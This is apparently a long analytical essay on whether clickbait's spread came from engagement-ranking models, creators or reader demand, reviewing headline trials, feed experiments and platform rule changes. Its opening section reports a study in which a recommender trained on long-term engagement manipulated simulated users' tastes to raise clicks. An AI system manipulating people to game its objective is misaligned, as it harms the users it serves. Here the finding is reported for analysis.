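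*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a ranking model can learn to shift people's tastes towards whatever makes them click, because training that rewards engagement over a long period gives it an incentive to do so. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them, so a system can raise future engagement by moving users towards those tastes. A system trained only to get the next click doesn't have this incentive.

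Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simulated users. Each user had tastes that could drift in response to the recommendations, and users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which let the recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They also scored the items users had chosen by the users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A third recommender had a long-term target that also rewarded high scores on these two measures.

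| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the extra measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement and moved users' tastes into a narrow range. The content they ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Adding the extra measures to the recommender's target largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The recommender trained on immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, though less, so a system can change users' tastes even when its training doesn't reward doing so.

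This probably did not happen on real platforms in the years when clickbait spread. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which the long-term system would manipulate its users, and they say that not every real setting will have that property. They add that recommenders have traditionally aimed at users' current desires, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful manipulation occurs. Long-term training has become more common since, with notable work at YouTube and Meta, but a model that only predicts the next click is not optimised for the longer-term effects of its recommendations.

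Long-term training might even reduce clickbait. The claim assumes that readers become more willing to click on teasing headlines as they see more of them. If they grow tired of being disappointed instead, clickbait reduces future clicks, and a system that maximised engagement over months would show less of it than one that maximised immediate clicks. The experiment by Carroll and colleagues can't show which is true, because its simulated users don't face misleading headlines.

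### The limits of choosing from what exists

A defender of the platforms can object that a ranking model only selects from what creators have made, so if the feed is full of clickbait, creators must have supplied it.

The objection overlooks how little supply a feed needs. A platform can show the same post to any number of people, so 50 clickbait items can occupy the top 20 places in a million feeds at once. Large pools also contain more extreme items than small ones, even if the mix stays the same. Take the bell curves from earlier, in which ordinary items average a 5% click rate and clickbait 6%, and keep clickbait at 5% of the pool:

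| Items in the pool | Clickbait items in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 6 |
| 10,000 | about 10 |
| 100,000 | about 13 |
| 1,000,000 | about 15 |

Creators behave the same way throughout this table. As the pool grows, the click rate an item needs to reach the top 20 rises, and clickbait makes up a growing share of the items that can meet it. A feed limited to accounts the user follows may have about 1,000 candidates a day, the figure Facebook gave for its own feed. A feed that recommends posts from strangers can draw on far more, so it could show more clickbait even if creators wrote the same headlines.

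The table depends on the assumption that click rates vary equally for both kinds of item. If ordinary items vary more, because a few cover a disaster or an election result that everyone wants to read about, those few will take the top places in a very large pool. A large pool always has some items with unusually high click rates, but they don't have to be mostly clickbait.

Supply also matters for people who scroll a long way. If 50 posts in a pool of 1,000 are clickbait, ranking can show all 50 first to someone who looks through 200 posts a day. But unless the platform repeats posts, clickbait cannot exceed a quarter of what that person sees until creators write more of it.

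## The case for reader demand, and for a loop that cannot be split

Neither creators nor ranking models could have made clickbait succeed if readers had ignored it. One rival view is that readers' curiosity is the main cause, and that clickbait will spread wherever people choose stories one at a time and almost anyone can afford to publish. Another is that creators and the ranking model both mattered, but no one can say how much each contributed because each was responding to the other.

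### Street sales and cheap websites

Newspapers wrote sensational headlines a century before ranking models existed. *All the News That's Fit to Click* (Munger, 2019) traces them to the late nineteenth century, when faster presses and cheaper paper led publishers in large American cities to rely less on subscriptions and more on street sales. Unlike subscribers, who had already paid, passers-by decided on a whim whether to buy a paper, so publishers designed headlines to grab as much attention as possible. Some papers ran front-page quizzes that claimed to reveal the reader's personality.

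Munger sees clickbait as a return to these conditions, and the era of three national television networks as the exception. He relies on the economic theory of contestable markets, in which new firms can enter and leave freely, use the same technology as existing firms, and recover their investment when they leave. Online publishing comes close to this, because the software is almost free, freelancers do much of the writing, and nobody needs a licence. The number of internet firms in United States employment statistics rose from about 6,000 in 2007 to 15,000 in 2018. A publisher can start a cheap site, make money while a style works, and close the site when the style stops working.

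New publishers also need a good reputation less. Each story on Facebook competes on its own, and Munger argues that likes and shares from friends can make an unknown source seem credible.

This history shows that sensational headlines don't require a ranking model, but it fits the creator explanation as well as it fits the demand view, since the newspapers were adapting to daily sales. Demand alone can't explain the timing, because readers did not suddenly become curious in the early 2010s. The low cost of starting a publication explains more, but people could start blogs cheaply years earlier, and Munger notes that nearly all of them got almost no attention. The market matured only when social media gave unknown publishers an audience.

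Munger himself stresses how much depends on Facebook. In October 2017 the company tested a design that moved publishers' posts into a separate feed, and local media in the affected countries, including Slovakia and Cambodia, reported losing up to 75% of their audience. Their readers' curiosity is unlikely to have changed. Munger offers no new data, so his article is best read as an account of why demand could have such large effects once a platform connected it to cheap supply.

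### What readers clicked in Upworthy's trials

Randomised trials can show what readers click on when no ranking model chooses the headline. Upworthy, which at its peak reached more people than the *New York Times*, ran such trials on its own site. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published the records of 32,487 of them. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones. Each visitor saw one version at random in a sidebar, and all versions in a test appeared in the same position, so position could not favour any of them.

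*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 variants and 5.7 million clicks. Its main results come from the 12,448 trials that compared different headlines. People clicked on a headline 1.39% of the time on average. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise a click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, words expressing joy or fear reduced them, and words expressing anger had no clear effect.

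A lead of 2.3% would have little effect on a model's ranking. In the earlier bell-curve example, with 50 clickbait items in a pool of 1,000, it would put about 1.3 pieces of clickbait in the top 20, compared with 1 in a random selection. The difference in click rate between two whole headlines can be much larger than the effect of one word. For a story about a girl's reactions to cartoons of children, a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while one that called her comments "Incredibly Troubling" had 0.66%. Some of that gap may be luck, since the average headline in the main analysis received only about 52 clicks.

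Negative words are also a poor measure of clickbait, because an honest headline about an earthquake will contain some. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) use a measure closer to the withholding half of the definition. They scored headlines by how concrete their words are, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, and combined 8,977 Upworthy experiments. More concrete headlines got more clicks in tests where the headlines were mostly vague, while vaguer ones got more clicks in tests where they were mostly concrete.

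Readers therefore reward vagueness only up to a point. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias think this may explain why nine earlier results on curiosity headlines disagreed. Such headlines attracted more readers in two of them, fewer in three, and made no clear difference in four. However, their score does not measure withholding directly, because a headline can be full of concrete words and still hide how the story ends.

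A fault in the archive made little difference to the findings. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, report that 7,004 tests, or 22%, probably weren't properly randomised, because a web cache seems to have served one version at a time between June 2013 and January 2014. According to Matias (2024), Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, also got nearly identical results without those tests. It too found that negative emotion words increased clicks, as did third-person pronouns such as "she" and "they", which can hide who a story is about.

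The more serious limitation is that everyone in the trials was already on Upworthy's site. Many had presumably arrived by clicking on a similar headline, so the trials may overstate how much other people like such headlines. Demand does vary between readers. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) found in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* that older people and non-Democrats in the United States were more likely to consume clickbait.

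Demand also changed over time. Robertson and colleagues found that the odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation later that a story appeared in Upworthy's history, a far larger change than they found for negative words. They suggest the style worked best while it was new. Upworthy's audience may also have changed, but either way a click rate from 2013 is a poor guide to what readers wanted in 2015.

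### Rewritten headlines at Blendle

Blendle, a Dutch online kiosk that sells individual newspaper articles, provides a test outside viral publishing. Its editors rewrote newspaper headlines for a daily newsletter of about 12 articles. "How predictable is the weather?" became "Why is the weather forecast so often wrong?" In *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* (2017), Kuiken, Schuth and colleagues compared 1,828 such pairs from 202 newsletters. The average headline grew from 6 to 12 words, and the number of signal words such as "why" and "how" rose from 184 to 805.

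They then compared the click performance of rewritten headlines with and without each feature:

| Feature of the rewritten headline | Difference in performance score |
|---|---|
| Personal or possessive pronoun | +25 points |
| Negative word | +17 points |
| Signal word | +16 points |
| Question | −17 points |
| Number | no significant difference |

The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of actual clicks to the clicks expected from an item's position, after adding 1 to each. If 17 points means 0.17 on that scale, headlines with a negative word got about 12% more clicks than those without.

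Kuiken and colleagues did not randomise the headlines, so editors may have given the most enticing wording to the most interesting articles. Blendle also personalised the selection and order of articles for each subscriber, which makes this a less clean test than Upworthy's. When Kuiken and colleagues used all the features together to predict how well a headline would do, they did no better than guessing the average, so topic probably matters much more than style.

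Still, in both datasets, negative words and certain pronouns are associated with more clicks. Editors wrote the headlines in both cases, and in Upworthy's trials no ranking model decided which version a visitor saw. A model that learns to favour such wording in a feed may therefore be reflecting how readers already behave.

### Clicking without sharing

Readers who click on a clickbait headline may be less willing to share it. Jung, Stieglitz and colleagues (2022), in *Click me…! The influence of clickbait on user engagement in social media*, studied 4,410 Facebook posts that ten British and American news outlets published in one week of 2017. Posts with stock clickbait phrases in their headlines had 23% fewer reactions, 26% fewer shares and 21% fewer comments than similar posts without them. Posts with unusual punctuation such as "!!!" had 73% more reactions and more than twice as many shares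 and comments.

Posts with stock phrases may have lower figures because fewer people saw them, rather than because of readers' tastes. Jung and colleagues had total counts but no record of how many people saw each post, and Facebook was already demoting clickbait by then. The list of phrases was also broad enough to include "best", so a *Guardian* headline about the best Cyber Monday deals counted as having a stock phrase.

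If the pattern is real, what counts as demand depends on which behaviour a platform measures. A negative tone and a stock phrase may affect sharing differently. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the finding in its title and points out that such sharing would give journalists a reason to produce more negative articles. What readers share now would then change which articles they can choose from later.

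### Why the order of counting matters

Once creators respond to the ranking, any division of the blame depends on the order in which someone counts the causes. Suppose clickbait makes up a share s of the pool and the ranking model gives each piece k times as much exposure as any other item. Clickbait's share of what readers see is then

exposure = sk / (sk + 1 − s)

Let k be 3, and let creators' adaptation raise s from 0.05 to 0.30. All these numbers are invented.

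| Content pool | Exposure without click ranking (k = 1) | Exposure with click ranking (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation (5% clickbait) | 5% | 14% |
| After adaptation (30% clickbait) | 30% | 56% |

Exposure rises from 5% to 56%, or by 51 percentage points. Someone who counts the ranking model first will credit it with 9 points and creators with 43 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Someone who counts creators first will credit them with 25 points and the ranking model with 26. For the same feed, creators can therefore appear to be the main cause or slightly the lesser one, depending on which is counted first.

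Averaging the two orders attributes 17 points to the ranking model and 34 to creators. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable convention for dividing a total, but it assumes that every cell in the table could have occurred.

The cell with 30% exposure is doubtful because it assumes that creators filled the pool with clickbait even though no ranking model rewarded them for it. If they adapted only because of that reward, the pool without click ranking would have stayed at 5% clickbait, and the ranking model was necessary for all 51 points. Creators' adaptation was necessary for 43 of the same points, because exposure would have reached only 14% without it. The two contributions therefore add up to 94 points, when there are only 51 to explain.

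Reader demand makes that cell more doubtful. Sensational headlines sold newspapers on the street, and Upworthy could learn from its own trials which wording drew clicks, so creators can adapt to readers without a ranking model. If such direct feedback would have raised clickbait to 15% of the pool, removing click ranking would cut exposure from 56% to 15%, and the ranking model would be necessary for 41 percentage points rather than 51. The answer depends on what creators would have written without click ranking, which nobody observed.

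### Platform, readers and creators as one system

Quartz's *Facebook can't kill clickbait* (2016) argued that Facebook had "created the conditions necessary for clickbait to thrive" and described two loops. In one, publishers posted on Facebook, earned advertising money from the visitors it sent them, and spent more on their Facebook presence. In the other, readers stopped visiting publishers' sites directly, so publishers had less reason to build a loyal audience and turned to cheaper writing that could compete with baby pictures. The feed's design contributed by making all articles look alike, with a large headline and the publisher's name in tiny grey text.

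Under this argument, Facebook bears much of the responsibility even if its ranking model never favoured clickbait. However, Quartz offered no measurements, and it defined clickbait as content that exists only to show advertisements, a problem that better headlines alone would not solve.

De Pasquale and colleagues give the idea of a loop a mathematical form. They treat the recommender, users and creators as one dynamical system, in which each has an internal state that changes over time. For a user, the state might be an interest in some topic, and it changes according to

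xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, yₜ)

where x is the user's state, y is what the recommender shows and t is the time. Creators follow a similar rule, and whatever users and creators do becomes data for the recommender.

The invented example can be extended to include such a loop. Suppose that in each round creators close a tenth of the gap between clickbait's share of the pool and its share of exposure. With k at 3 and a pool that starts at 5% clickbait, the pool reaches about 30% clickbait after 14 rounds. If creators don't respond, the pool stays at 5% and exposure at 14%. If the ranking model gives clickbait no advantage, both stay at 5%. The pool changes only when creators respond and the ranking model gives clickbait an advantage, so the change can't be divided between the two causes.

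The pool can change even if no creator adopts a new style. In one example by De Pasquale and colleagues, 200 users prefer one creator and 10 prefer another. Showing everyone their favourite gives the second creator less than 5% of the exposure. Creators in the example tend to leave if they get less than 10%, so this one almost certainly quits, and the value the small group gets falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Publishers of plain headlines could disappear from a feed in the same way, deciding to stop because the ranking model brought them too few readers.

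De Pasquale and colleagues study fairness, polarisation and popularity rather than clickbait, and their examples are illustrations, not estimates from a real platform. They focus on self-reinforcing loops, but Upworthy's falling click rates suggest that a clickbait loop may also limit itself, because if readers tire of a style, k will fall and creators will have less reason to use it. In the invented example k never falls, so the pool would eventually become almost entirely clickbait.

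Because of the loop, researchers can't give each cause a fixed share of the blame, but they can still measure the effect of a particular change. In the example, switching off click ranking after creators have adapted would immediately cut exposure from 56% to 30%, because the pool would still be the same. Whether exposure then fell further would depend on how creators responded.

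## What ranking does when the content is held fixed

Researchers have compared engagement ranking with other ways of ordering feeds on Twitter (now X), Facebook and Instagram, but nearly all measured anger, partisanship or source quality instead of clickbait.

Twitter itself ran the largest of these comparisons. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used a long-running experiment in which the company kept nearly 2 million randomly chosen daily active accounts on a feed that showed the newest posts first. Because of the random selection, differences between their feeds and everyone else's came from the ranking, not from users' tastes. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. Comparing the same two groups would have worked equally well for counting clickbait.

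### Anger on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two lists of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One list held the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking model would have shown, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference that engagement ranking made, in standard deviations of the chronological results:

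| Judgement | Ranked list compared with chronological list |
|---|---|
| Author sounds angry | +0.47 |
| Author sounds angry (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet attacks a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for clickbait because they compare what the model selected with what people said they wanted. For political tweets the two differed, as they do when someone clicks on a teasing headline and regrets it. But readers slightly preferred the ranked list for tweets in general. So engagement ranking made the feed much angrier, but readers did not consider it worse overall.

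The two lists did not come from exactly the same pool, since the chronological one contained only the newest posts from followed accounts. A third list comes closer to a fixed-content comparison. Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had judged. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, which drew on the same tweets. But Twitter's model had already chosen about half of those tweets, so Milli and colleagues could not show what readers would have picked from everything available. Their list was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents, so it is a doubtful standard of quality.

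### Untrustworthy sources on Facebook

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds from late September to late December 2020. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the ranked feed, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

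According to Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. They argue that this result reflects an unusual period. During the trial, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed to limit false claims of voter fraud after the presidential election. In a separate dataset covering more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around the same time.

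The emergency changes probably don't explain the whole gap. The ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was about 59% of the chronological feed's. If the changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the trial, it would have been about 78% of the chronological feed's without them. This is only a rough check, because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports, while Bagchi and colleagues used published ratings of news outlets.

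Facebook had also been demoting low-quality sources before the election, and those demotions may matter more than the predictions of engagement. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post and high-quality outlets 915, so a model that learned only from reactions would probably have moved the low-quality outlets up. The averages are weak evidence for this, because a few very large outlets can dominate them and posts that more people see get more reactions. Still, they suggest that the ranked feed was cleaner because Facebook deliberately demoted low-quality sources.

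The trial on Facebook therefore measured the combined effect of engagement ranking and the company's demotions. If the demotions targeted sources more than tone, that may explain why the ranked feed showed less content from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content.

### News and entertainment on X

Two experiments on X in 2023 found that its ranked feed contained much less news than its chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. For several hundred participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the model was selecting popular posts as intended.

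Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, had 243 people use each feed for a week, in random order, and recorded the tweets they saw. The ranked feed had fewer links to news sites, and the outlets it linked to were less extreme, by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 42. The difference in the outlets' reliability was not statistically significant, although the abstract calls them "slightly more reliable". Earlier audits using automated accounts had found that Twitter's ranking slightly favoured low-quality news sources.

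Published shares like these allow a rough estimate of k, which in the earlier invented example was the exposure that ranking gives one kind of item relative to everything else. A value above 1 means that ranking favours that kind. The estimates below treat the chronological feed as if it were the pool:

| Kind of content | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment accounts, X | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.4 | Gauthier and colleagues |
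| Political activists, X | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.4 | Gauthier and colleagues |
| News outlets, X | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.35 | Gauthier and colleagues |
| Tweets with news links, X | 3.26% | 0.94% | 0.28 | Wang and colleagues |
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | not given here | 40.9% lower share | about 0.6 | Guess and colleagues |

Ranking clearly changes what people see, but the kinds of content it favoured here had a k of only 1.4, less than half the 3 in the invented example. At 1.4, clickbait would rise from 5% of the pool to about 7% of what people see. The k for clickbait itself could be higher, because these are broad categories of account and each contains both plain and teasing posts.

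The table also helps explain how ranked tweets can be more partisan while ranked news is less extreme. If X shows more activists and fewer news outlets, the feed as a whole can become angrier while the remaining news links come from more moderate outlets.

The low values for news are weak evidence of whether readers like it, because code the company released suggests the ranked feed demoted tweets with external links. Such a rule would also demote classic clickbait headlines, which earn money only by sending readers to another site. So a count of linked clickbait on X in 2023 might have found less of it in the ranked feed even if users clicked on it eagerly.

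### Clickbait in YouTube's recommendations

YouTube is the only platform here where researchers studied clickbait directly. In *The good, the bad and the bait*, Zannettou, Chatzis and colleagues (2018) collected data on about 206,000 videos, labelled a small number by hand and trained a neural network to classify the rest. They defined clickbait as videos that uploaders had deliberately mislabelled to gain views, which is close to the exaggeration half of Facebook's definition. They concluded that YouTube's recommendation engine did not take clickbait into account and could therefore recommend misleading videos.

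This does not show that the engine favoured clickbait. If a tenth of all videos are clickbait and the engine ranks them no differently from other videos, about a tenth of its recommendations will be clickbait too. To show that it favoured them, a study would have to compare the share of clickbait in its recommendations with the share in the whole pool of videos, or in recommendations from a different ranking.

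*Clickbait in YouTube Prevention, Detection and Analysis of the Bait* (2021), a later paper that presents a model for detecting clickbait, describes another result from earlier research, that people who clicked on one clickbait video were likely to be recommended more. The engine could therefore be showing some viewers a lot of clickbait and others little, without raising the total. Suppose again that a tenth of videos are clickbait, and that four in ten recommendations after a clickbait video lead to another one, but only one in fifteen after any other video. If a tenth of the videos people watch are also clickbait, it still makes up a tenth of all recommendations.

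According to the same paper, the earlier research also found that few of the clickbait videos in its data had disappeared from YouTube by January 2017. But a platform can leave a video online and seldom recommend it, so this finding doesn't show how YouTube ranked the videos. The offline tests on TikTok and Adressa by Wang, Feng and colleagues are more direct evidence that a ranking model trained on clicks favours disappointing items over satisfying ones.

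### Reordering live feeds

Outside researchers can now rerank a feed while people use it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension that sent the top 30 to 50 items served by Facebook, X or Reddit to the researchers' server, which changed the selection or order of the items before the user saw them. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives, and ran the experiment from September 2024 to February 2025.

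Three of the alternatives added or replaced posts. The other two only reordered the posts the platform had served, so they held the content fixed. One moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and had no statistically significant effect on an index of hostility between supporters of the two main American parties. The other did the same but also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage, and it reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations. However, the two results were too close to tell apart.

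An effect of 0.042 standard deviations is small, but the intervention was mild. It applied only on desktop computers and only to posts that already ranked near the top of the feed. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, by Piccardi and colleagues, moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down. According to Stray and colleagues, that experiment changed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while their own five alternatives together changed it by about 1.5.

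Averaged over all five alternatives, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Reordering the available posts could not have increased time on X if X's own ranking had already maximized it. Some of the alternatives also brought in new posts, so the increase doesn't prove that X's ordering was at fault. But it is a reason to doubt the assumption, common in models of creators, that the platform ranks without error. Some of the hostile or sensational content at the top of a feed may be there by mistake, without increasing the time people spend on the platform.

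Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of two alternatives that added posts from accounts they didn't follow. Removing hostile content and pleasing users are separate aims, and an experiment on clickbait would have to measure both.

### How fixed was the content?

In all these experiments, earlier ranking had already shaped the pool of posts, partly by changing which accounts users followed. When Gauthier and colleagues moved people from the chronological to the ranked feed, the participants began to follow more conservative accounts, so their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A chronological feed therefore doesn't show what someone would have seen without a ranking model, because the model may have suggested many of the accounts in it.

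Creators also shape the pool of posts, even for people whose feeds aren't ranked. The nearly 2 million accounts in Twitter's control group had chronological feeds, but those feeds showed tweets by people who were writing for everyone else. If those writers had learned to sound angry because anger spread in ranked feeds, the control group would have seen angrier tweets too.

This can make the ranking model look more or less important than it was at the start. With k at 3, ranking raises clickbait's exposure by 9 percentage points when 5% of the pool is clickbait and by 26 points when 30% is. At 90% it adds only about 6 points, because almost everything is clickbait. A trial that reports only the difference in percentage points can produce very different results for the same ranking model, depending on how far creators had adapted before the trial began. Estimates of k would be easier to compare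 between years and platforms.

Platforms had also added filters against clickbait by the time of these trials. Facebook announced its first measures in 2014 and stricter ones in 2016 and 2017. A count of clickbait in its feed in 2020 would have covered only what those measures let through, and could have been lower for the ranked feed than for the chronological one. We could infer little from that about the feed in 2013, before Facebook announced any of these measures.

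Finally, short trials miss any response from creators, because a few thousand participants are too few for publishers to notice or write for. This helps a fixed-content comparison by keeping the pool of content steady, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the result to predict what would happen if the platform changed everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot estimate the effects of such a change, and they expect creators' incentives to make the benefits of their rankings larger.

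### An experiment on clickbait itself

The experiment that would settle the matter needs the whole pool, including the posts that never reach the user. For each participant, the platform would record every post available on a given day, which on Facebook means more than 1,000. Raters would read a sample of the linked articles and judge whether each headline withheld or exaggerated something, without knowing where any model had placed it. The researchers would then put the same posts in several orders:

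- by predicted clicks, with all demotions of clickbait switched off
- by predicted clicks, with the demotions on
- by how satisfied readers say they are after reading
- at random.

A random order is a better baseline than a chronological one because it gives no advantage to accounts that post every few minutes. If clickbait were more common in the top 20 by predicted clicks than in the random 20, the ranking model would be favouring it without creators changing anything that day. If the two shares were equal, the ranking-model explanation would fail for that pool. The second order would show how much clickbait the filters remove, and the third would show whether readers object to it.

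Parts of this design already exist. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which 141 people saw two feeds side by side, both built from tweets in their own X feed. One feed followed X's engagement ranking, the other ranked the tweets by a specified value, and participants had to identify the feed that reflected that value. The same method would work for clickbait, but a browser extension can collect only tweets X has already selected.

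Researchers would need fewer than 200 independently chosen headlines from each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a clickbait share of 14% and one of 5%. In practice they would need more, because popular posts appear in many people's feeds, so the headlines would not all be independent.

Access is the harder requirement, because only the platform has the full pool of posts and can turn off its own demotions. The dispute over the 2020 trial shows why outsiders would also want a log of every change to the ranking during the experiment. To study the years when clickbait first spread, they would also need a pool from before creators had adapted and a model trained on clicks from that time. A platform that had kept its old posts and click records could still run that comparison offline.

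## What creators did when the ranking rule changed

If creators write for the ranking rule, a new rule should change what they write. To estimate what would have happened under the old rule, researchers have used the same sites' traffic on another platform and the same newspapers' print editions. They measured visits, political news, partisan wording and headline style. They did not count clickbait before and after a rule against it, so their results are only indirect evidence about clickbait.

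### Visits after Facebook demoted engagement bait

Facebook began to demote engagement bait on 18 December 2017. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compares the visitors that 136 news sites received from Facebook with those they received from Twitter, which did not change its ranking at the time. The monthly figures cover October 2017 to March 2018 and come from comScore, which tracks the browsing of over 2 million people in the United States.

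The change in visits from Twitter serves as an estimate of how visits from Facebook would have changed without the new rule. Suppose a site's visits from Facebook fell to 0.80 of their old level while its visits from Twitter fell to 0.93. Dividing 0.80 by 0.93 gives 0.86, a fall of 14% relative to Twitter. Chiou and Tucker found an average fall of this size. Their text gives 24% at one point, but their coefficient supports only 14%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 1%, and it is significant only at the 10% level.

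The newest quarter of the sites lost the most, about 37% by these estimates, while the oldest quarter lost nothing. Chiou and Tucker suggest that newer sites had fewer loyal readers and so relied more on engagement bait, but this is a guess because they had no data on the posts themselves. Their sample, with an average founding year of 1945, leans towards established news organisations, which probably used less engagement bait than the pages Facebook was targeting.

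The evidence that creators responded comes from January, because the earlier loss of visits does not show that anyone changed what they posted. Chiou and Tucker split the sites by a score for search-engine optimisation, which rates how well a site is set up to attract visitors from search results. Sites with high scores returned to their earlier level of Facebook visits in January, but sites with low scores did not. Chiou and Tucker think the more skilled sites either replaced engagement bait with something equally effective or found another way to game the new rule.

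The timing makes this hard to trust. The analysis treats all of December as coming after the change, although the new rule applied on only 14 of its 31 days. A 14% fall in visits over the whole month would require a fall of about 31% from the 18th onwards. Facebook also phased in its stricter demotions of repeat offenders over several weeks, so one would expect the heaviest losses in January, but the high-scoring sites recovered that month. Their dip in December may have had another cause, such as a difference in how people use the two platforms over the holidays.

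Chiou and Tucker also compared November with October to check whether Facebook visits were already falling before the change. They report no evidence of an earlier trend because the result was not significant. But the coefficient was −0.217, a larger fall than the −0.149 in their main analysis, and it missed significance only because the estimate was even less precise. They add that leaving out October does not alter their results, which slightly reduces the concern about an earlier trend.

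Publishers had worried more about another change, made in late January 2018, that promoted posts from friends and family. Chiou and Tucker estimate that it reduced Facebook visits by a further 4%, but their interval runs from a 19% fall to a 14% rise. This interval is too wide to tell whether the change gave publishers anything to adapt to.

### Print editions as a comparison

Newspapers allow a more direct test because researchers can read the published stories. Many stories also appear in print, where no feed ranks them, so the print edition gives some idea of what editors would choose without Facebook.

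Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared what a sample of German newspapers posted on Facebook with their print editions. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook updated its feed to show more high-quality content from news publishers and fewer uninformative posts. Relative to print, the newspapers increased the substantive political news they posted on Facebook by about 30%.

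The mix of political viewpoints in each newspaper's posts also broadened. The increase was politically balanced, except that the newspapers gave disproportionately more coverage to Die Linke, a left-wing party that had previously received too little. As a result, the concentration of viewpoints within each newspaper fell by about half a standard deviation.

This is better evidence of a creator response than the American traffic data, because it shows publishers supplying more of what the new rule rewarded. It also shows that creators can adapt to a rule in a way that helps readers. The print comparison rules out more political news to report as the explanation. It is less useful for ruling out other changes in how newspapers used Facebook in those years, since those changes would not affect print editions. Newspapers may also have posted more political news by choosing different articles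 to share, without writing any new ones, although the content pool changes either way.

*Platforms as Editors*, a working paper by Shen (2025), examines the wording of headlines in eleven major American newspapers. Shen matched the print and online headlines of articles and linked them to the newspapers' Facebook posts. Shen measures slant by whether a headline uses phrases more typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress. Negative scores lean left, positive scores lean right, and scores near zero are neutral.

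One *New York Times* article was headlined "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" on Facebook and "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act" in print. The first had a slant score of −7.17 and the second 0, presumably because Democrats used the law's full name more often. Few readers would notice a partisan difference. Both versions had the same score in about 90% of 405,712 pairs of online and print headlines, so the findings about slant depend on the other 10%.

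On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to reduce political content. Shen compared posts from the three weeks before and after. Shen counted a story as more political if its print headline was more slanted in either direction, then examined how the Facebook wording varied with that slant, controlling for differences between newspapers and between days.

| Change for each extra point in the print headline | Before | After |
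|---|---|---|
| Gap in slant between Facebook and print | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amount of slant on Facebook | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Gap in sentiment between Facebook and print | 0.17 | 0.19 |

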